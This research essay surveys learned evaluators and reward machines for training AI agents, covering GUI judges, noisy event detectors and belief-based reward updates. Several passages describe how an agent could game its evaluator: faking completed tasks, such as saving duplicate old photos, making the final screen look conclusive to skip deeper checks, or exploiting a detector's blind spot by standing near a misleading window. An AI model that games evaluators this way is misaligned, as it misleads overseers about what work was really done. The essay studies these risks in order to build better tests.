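If an agent succeeds 10% of the time and an evaluator is right 90% of the time, the share of accepted attempts that are real successes is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or one half. Dai et al. and Cui et al. both use this calculation to predict what happens when an evaluator picks the best of several attempts. It assumes that the evaluator's errors are random, which may stop being true once the agent trains on the evaluator's verdicts.

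### Comparing the screen with a finished example

Giving the judge an example of success takes fewer resources. In *GSAR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the final screenshot of a successful run and have a vision-language model mark the parts that matter for the task, such as a switch in the right position. During training, the judge receives this marked reference, the current screen and the agent's action history, and decides after each step whether the task is complete.

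On more than 300 AndroidWorld runs, this method averaged 91.5% accuracy across four judge models. For one of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, the evidence changed the accuracy as follows:

| Evidence besides the current screen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Action history | 76.8% |
| Marked reference | 86.4% |
| Action history and unmarked reference | 90.5% |
| Action history and marked reference | 92.1% |

The reference helped more than the history, but the history still added almost six points. The history can show that the agent completed an intermediate step that is not visible on the final screen.

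The reference also makes the judge depend on one version of success. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have other valid solutions. For example, a script in the desktop benchmark rejected an agent that had renamed a photo "Mount Huashan.jpg" because the script's list of accepted names had "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" instead. Deletions are also hard to judge, since the deleted object is no longer on the screen. When the task is to answer a question, the judge may reward the agent for reaching the right page before it has given the answer.

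### Training on these evaluators

Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B in one pass through 6,000 generated desktop tasks, with 16 attempts per task. The model's success rate on the desktop benchmark rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN's verdicts as the reward, and to 30.5% with ProRe's. Dai and colleagues used ProRe to choose among repeated attempts rather than to train an agent. This raised one agent's success rate from 56.5% to 67.2%.

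For GSAR, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on 42 AndroidWorld tasks and tested it on the full benchmark of 116, which includes those 42. Its success rate rose from 26.7% to 30.2%, or about four more tasks. Training on handwritten rules raised it to 32.8%, or about seven more tasks.

They also built 86 tasks of their own and trained on half of them. Success rose by 23.2 points on the training half but by 8.1 points overall. If both figures come from the same runs, success on the other half fell by about seven points, so the agent may have learned the training tasks without improving on new ones.

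One comparison in the same paper suggests possible exploitation. A judge that read the action history without a reference accepted many failed runs. Agents trained with this judge earned higher rewards than agents trained with GSAR but succeeded less often. The higher rewards are weak evidence that the agents learned to exploit the judge, since a lenient judge gives higher scores even to an agent that has learned nothing.

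None of these three papers reports a test of sustained optimisation. Higher success rates after training are encouraging but do not rule out exploitation, because training on Robometer raised success at opening the middle drawer but also made opening the wrong drawer more common. A suitable test would continue training long after success levels off, track the evaluator's acceptance rate against independently measured success, and have people examine the failures that the evaluator accepts.

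Such a test should look for exploits aimed at the checks, because the agent also controls part of the environment that the evaluator inspects. An agent asked to take two photos might save two copies of an old picture in the gallery. VAGEN stops as soon as it finds clear evidence, so an agent could avoid the deeper checks by making the final screen look conclusive. ProRe writes its checking tasks from the instruction alone, so the agent's text cannot influence which checks ProRe runs. But Cui and colleagues argue that checks written without access to the trajectory can be irrelevant.

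### A reward machine with a learned detector

With a structured record, a detector only has to identify simple facts, such as whether a drawer is open, rather than judge whether a whole run deserves a reward. The detector never receives the agent's commentary. A reward machine then combines the detector's outputs with what happened earlier.

In RM-VLM, a language model writes the machine from a task description, and the vision-language model Gemma-4-31B answers questions about individual images. The generated machine handled every sequence of events correctly in 114 of 120 attempts. Parac and Ardon used machines written by experts for the training experiments, so those results do not show how the language model's mistakes in writing the machine would affect training.

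One of their tests shows why separate memory helps. They asked a vision-language model to estimate progress in shuffled images of an agent that had to reach a triangle and then a circle. The images did not show whether the agent had already visited the triangle. The correlation between estimated progress and the true order of the images was 0.54. It rose to 0.99 when they used detected events to split the run at the triangle and estimated progress separately in each part.

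The detector still makes mistakes, and a machine that trusts every answer turns a brief mistake into a lasting one. Suppose the coffee robot patrols the office for 100 steps, and at each step the detector has an independent 2% chance of reporting a request that nobody made. The chance of at least one false report is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

After a false report, the machine stays in its new state even if no further reports follow, so the next handover earns the full point. If errors cluster, as they may in consecutive video frames, fewer runs contain an error, but a 2% error rate is still enough to spoil many runs.

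### Keeping a belief instead of a single state

The alternative is to store a probability for each machine state. Parac and Ardon update these probabilities after each set of detections D:

new belief in u′ ∝ Σᵤ (old belief in u) × C(u, u′, D)

C(u, u′, D) = Σ_L P(L | u) × [1 if events L move the machine from u to u′, otherwise 0] × P(D | L)

The second sum runs over the sets of events L that might have happened. P(L | u) is how likely those events are in machine state u, and P(D | L) is how likely the detector is to report D if they happened. The probability that the detector reports a single event is the true positive rate if the event happened and the false positive rate if it did not. With several events, the method multiplies their probabilities. It then rescales the beliefs to add up to 1.

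Suppose a new request arrives with probability 1% at each step, whatever the machine state. The detector reports 90% of real requests and has a false positive rate of 2%. The robot starts out certain that nobody has asked for coffee, and then the detector reports a request. The two possible explanations have the weights

request: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0090

no request: 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198

The probability that a request was made is therefore 0.0090 / 0.0288, or about 31%. Real requests are so rare that more than two thirds of such reports are false. A handover has an expected reward of 0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × (−0.2), or about 0.18, whereas a machine that treated the detector's report as correct would give a reward of 1.

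The reward in RM-VLM is the change in the expected total reward so far. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final estimate of what the agent has earned, apart from discounting and shaping rewards. If later evidence corrects a false belief, the agent loses the reward it gained from that belief.

### Results with noisy labels

Parac and Ardon tested the method on a simulated robot arm that learned from recorded behaviour in a scene with a drawer, a window, locks and a cube. The table shows success rates for different ways of tracking the machine state. The simple belief weighs the detector's reports by their reliability but ignores which events can happen in each machine state. For example, it doesn't take into account that a drawer cannot open until it is unlocked.

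| Task | Trusting every label | Simple belief | Full belief | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

Storing probabilities did not help by itself, since the simple belief did no better than trusting every label. The improvement came from the knowledge about possible events. That knowledge was not enough for the second task, which depended on recognising a closed drawer and window, the condition that the vision-language model labelled least reliably.

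In a grid world, Parac and Ardon also flipped 2% of the labels at random. On a task that required visiting six objects in the right colour order, agents using the full belief succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 55% for agents that trusted every label. On a task that required avoiding triangles, the figures were 85% and 70%.

RM-VLM also beat rewards from a vision-language model that judged the whole task at once. An agent trained with RM-VLM collected three boxes in the right order in 74% of episodes, against about 20% with either of two such rewards. Part of this advantage comes from the machine's memory, although the agents in the comparison had a recurrent network to remember earlier steps.

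*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* addresses the harder problem of learning the machine itself from unreliable labels. Its algorithm, Prob-IRM, samples possible event sequences from each noisy recording and searches for a simple machine that fits most of them. It searches again when the machine's estimates at the end of episodes differ too much from the actual outcomes.

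In the simulated office, Prob-IRM solved the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task even when an event reported by the noisy detectors had only an 80% chance of having happened. A method that learned reward machines but trusted every label did much worse with noisy labels than with noise-free ones, where it worked. A recurrent network did not reliably solve the office tasks at any noise level.

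At 80% reliability, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, began to struggle with four, and did very badly with five. The chance of recording a successful run without any label errors falls exponentially with the length of the task, so the algorithm has few clean examples of longer tasks to learn from.

Small errors can also build up in a belief. When the researchers made all three detectors for the coffee task noisy, agents with the correct handwritten machine did worse than agents with a learned one. At each step, false reports moved a little more probability to "task complete", and the episode ended once the probabilities of the end states together reached 50%. This probability grew more slowly with the learned machine.

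Prob-IRM still needs an end-state judge. It assumes that something else, such as a human supervisor, reports with certainty when an episode has ended and whether the agent reached the goal.

### Random errors and errors that the learner seeks out

A belief over machine states is a form of the belief-based reward that Everitt and colleagues propose, so its protection depends on the same condition, that the probabilities are correct wherever the learner goes. RM-VLM uses one true positive rate and one false positive rate per event, estimated from a sample of recorded runs and therefore averaged over the places the recorded agent visited.

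Suppose the coffee robot's detector always mistakes the reflection from one window for a request. Recorded runs spend 1% of their steps by that window, and the false positive rate elsewhere is about 1%, so the average rate is about 2%. If the robot learns to stand by the window, its false positive rate rises to 100%, but the update still uses 2%. With the numbers from the earlier example, each consecutive report multiplies the belief that nobody asked by 0.0198 / 0.0288, or 0.6875.

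| Consecutive false reports | Belief in a request | Expected reward for a handover, according to the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −0.20 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 85% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.97 |

After ten steps by the window, the robot earns almost as much for unwanted coffee as for a real delivery. The belief slows the exploit but doesn't remove it, because the update counts each view of the same reflection as new evidence, as with the repeated digs in one hole.

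*RM-VLM* leaves this problem largely untested. Most of its agents learned from fixed recordings, so they could not search for new detector errors during training. The researchers also selected the best saved version of each policy by testing it in the environment, which could hide a later decline. The only agents that learned by acting were in the grid world, where the final detector was almost 100% accurate and had hardly any errors to find.

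A direct test would give a learner a detector with a known blind spot and let it train by acting. Developers could compare the belief with the true events in the learner's own runs, and re-estimate the error rates as its behaviour changes. If the errors depend on where the robot stands, new average rates would not be enough, and the detector model would also need to include the robot's position or treat repeated reports from one place as a single piece of evidence.
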